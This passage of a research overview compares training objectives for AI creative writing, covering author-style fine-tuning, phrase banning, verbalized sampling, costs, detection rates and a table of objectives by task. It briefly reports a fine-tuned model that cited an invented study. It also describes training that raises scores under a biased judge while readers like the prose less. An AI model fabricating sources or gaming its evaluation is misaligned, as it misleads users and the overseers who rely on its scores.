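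Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that the two groups gave different reasons. General readers mainly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. General readers hardly agreed with each other about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Their low agreement could reflect varied tastes, as the researchers expected, or careless judging. Either way, a reward model conditioned only on whether a reader was an expert would still miss much of the variation among general readers.

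Both groups favoured the models' writing more after fine-tuning, and readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the human imitations for 28 of the 30 authors. The amount of text an author had published made no clear difference. Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of the prompted excerpts, but no measurable part of their choices after fine-tuning. Because GPT-4o had already undergone preference training, the study supports adding a later stage that trains the model to match a chosen writer, rather than omitting preference training.

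The study did not test whether a fine-tuned model can write many different stories, because each model wrote one excerpt for its author, from a description that already supplied the events. The human competitors were also imitating someone else's style, so the results don't show that readers prefer the models to the original authors or to MFA writers working in their own voices. For longer work, *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek et al., 2026) reports that training on examples that lead from a prompt to a complete book moves a model from assistant-style prose towards literary writing.

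### Less predictable prose and cheaper ways to get it

Prose can become less predictable without becoming more enjoyable. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (August 2026) reviewed a model from a new lab that attributes the sameness of AI prose to training, and found its writing less predictable but "not necessarily any better". This is one reviewer's judgement, but it fits Damani and colleagues' story experiment, in which training on the discriminator alone kept stories close to the human range but hardly raised their win rate. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* reports a similar imbalance, in which creativity scores rose 164% over supervised fine-tuning but coherence rose only 28% and clarity 16%.

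A developer who mainly objects to a model's verbal habits can target them directly. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compares a model's output with human text to find phrases the model overuses, some of them more than 1,000 times as common as in human writing. When the model produces a banned phrase, the paper's sampler goes back and chooses a different continuation. It could suppress over 8,000 patterns without harming quality, whereas banning tokens made the output unusable at 2,000. A related training method, which lowers the probability of the token that begins each unwanted phrase, removed 90% of the overused patterns while largely preserving performance in mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing. DPO removed fewer patterns and made the writing worse.

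Banning phrases doesn't change what the stories are about. A model that can't write "Elias" or "lighthouse", two of the words Hamilton and Mimno counted, can still write the same plot about another solitary keeper. Thennal and Hatzel measured similarity in themes, actions and outcomes, which a list of phrases doesn't cover.

A small project shows how a narrow target can also damage the writing. Kannike (2026), in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, scored text by counting habits such as em dashes, lists of three and signposting phrases. The original model scored 121 per 1,000 words, and human writing usually scores under 15. An intermediate version scored 9.9, but it wrote opinion pieces without an opinion, cited an invented study, and joined clauses with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original. It did what the prompt asked in 60% of its answers, compared with 78%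 for the original.

Kannike then kept only training answers that also took a position when asked, used the right grammatical person and avoided invented studies. The final model did what the prompt asked 80% of the time and scored 12.5. Kannike reports that the model's voice is flat and that it still invents names and places. The scores come from Kannike's own detector, and no readers have yet compared the models blind.

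Verbalized sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 alongside their theory of typicality bias, needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke, then picks one at random. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting. However, the stated probabilities may not match those of any human population, and the model has to write several responses for each one used. The method also can't supply a kind of story that the model never lists.

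Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, aim for similar variety from a single response. They train a model to insert marked spans that push its writing towards the more creative style of a base model while keeping the quality of a post-trained one. Annotators rated the model's stories more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. The stories were also at least as diverse as those from several models used together, including when compared on narrative structure.

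A creativity rating doesn't measure overall preference, and a comparison with other models doesn't show how close the stories come to human variety. CreativeInstruct also gives the developer no explicit target for how often each kind of story should appear. But its results suggest that variety can help later reward training. Starting GRPO from the CreativeInstruct model instead of the usual one raised results by about 4% on the AMC mathematics contest and 5 percentage points on the MATH benchmark.

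### Costs

Matching human writing requires suitable human examples, which developers may find hard to obtain for private advice or an unusual genre. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) needs no reward model or answer checker, but it does need human completions. Standard preference optimisation can work with only comparisons between machine-written responses.

Author-specific training is cheap once the books are available. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81. An MFA-trained writer in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The model's cost excludes the human work of turning short excerpts into a coherent book. Permission may also be a problem, because the researchers argue that a model trained on one author's books to imitate that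 author should not count as fair use under US copyright law.

Adversarial methods add a second model that has to improve at the right pace, and even Damani and colleagues' safeguards did not make training fully stable. DPO avoids this problem because it trains only one model, on a fixed set of choices.

Any approach is hard to evaluate when the judge shares a bias with the training signal. If a reward model overrates ornate prose and a similar model serves as the test judge, training can make the prose more ornate and raise the test score even if readers like it less. TEA's lead over normalised GRPO was clear under the reward model used in training, but not under a different judge. Using a different language model as the judge is only a partial safeguard, because its developers may have trained it on similar preferences. Testing with human readers avoids this problem, provided the results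 for different kinds of reader are kept separate.

Text that matches human writing is also harder to detect, and this follows from the goal itself. On an equal mixture of human and machine texts, the best possible detector is right with probability

½ + ½ × total variation distance.

In the earlier example, 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's stories were ominous, so the distance between them was 0.4. A detector that used only tone could therefore be right 70% of the time. If training removed every difference between the two sets of texts, no detector could be right more than 50% of the time.

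In the author study, the detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted models' excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models'. Another detector, GPTZero, identified 91% of the prompted models' excerpts and none of the fine-tuned models'. A detector trained on the output of such fine-tuned models might do better, because that output probably still differs from human writing. For now, a teacher or publisher who relies on these tools would miss nearly all of this text. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest requiring prominent disclosure that a work came from AI. Their readers judged blind, so the study can't show whether they would still prefer the AI writing if they knew its source.

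### Which objective suits which task

The table lists the best-supported objective for each kind of task. Some of the evidence consists of worked examples, which show what would happen under stated assumptions, not what readers have been observed to prefer.

| Task | Suitable objective | Evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to a question with a checkable result | Standard reward maximisation | Variety has no value here, and rivals' gains in mathematics differed between research groups | Some rivals did score higher |
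| A checkable problem with many attempts allowed | Matching a target with failures removed | α-DPG had the highest coverage in 256 attempts at Lean proofs | Needs an automatic checker |
| A summary of a supplied source | A reward for faithfulness first and style second | Yu and colleagues cut summaries with hallucinations from 7.34% to 1.08% | Single runs, judged by the training reward model |
| A reply for a known community | A reward conditioned on that community | Human judges preferred replies trained with the forum's name by 46.5% to 37.1% | Little gain over a model given the names but no preference training |
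| A passage in one author's style | Supervised fine-tuning on that author | In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 58% of experts' choices and 70% of general readers' favoured it on quality | Short excerpts, with variety untested |
| Several drafts for a reader to choose from | Matching readers' tastes, or verbalized sampling | Four matched drafts include the favourite style for 85% of readers in the worked example | No test of whether readers end up with a better draft |
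| Many drafts with automatic selection | Training for the highest scores, with a specialised selector | Li and colleagues raised best-of-N scores, and writers preferred WQRM's selections 66% of the time | Nobody has tested the two together on fiction |
| Stories for many different users | Matching human stories, with a test of quality | VARL kept the spread of features close to human and won 22% of comparisons with human stories | Language-model judges only |
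| Simulating a population's answers | Matching that population's distribution | Spectrum Tuning reduced divergence from 0.228 to 0.069 compared with instruction tuning | Mostly short answers; in stories, the method of Jiang and colleagues barely changed the gender split |
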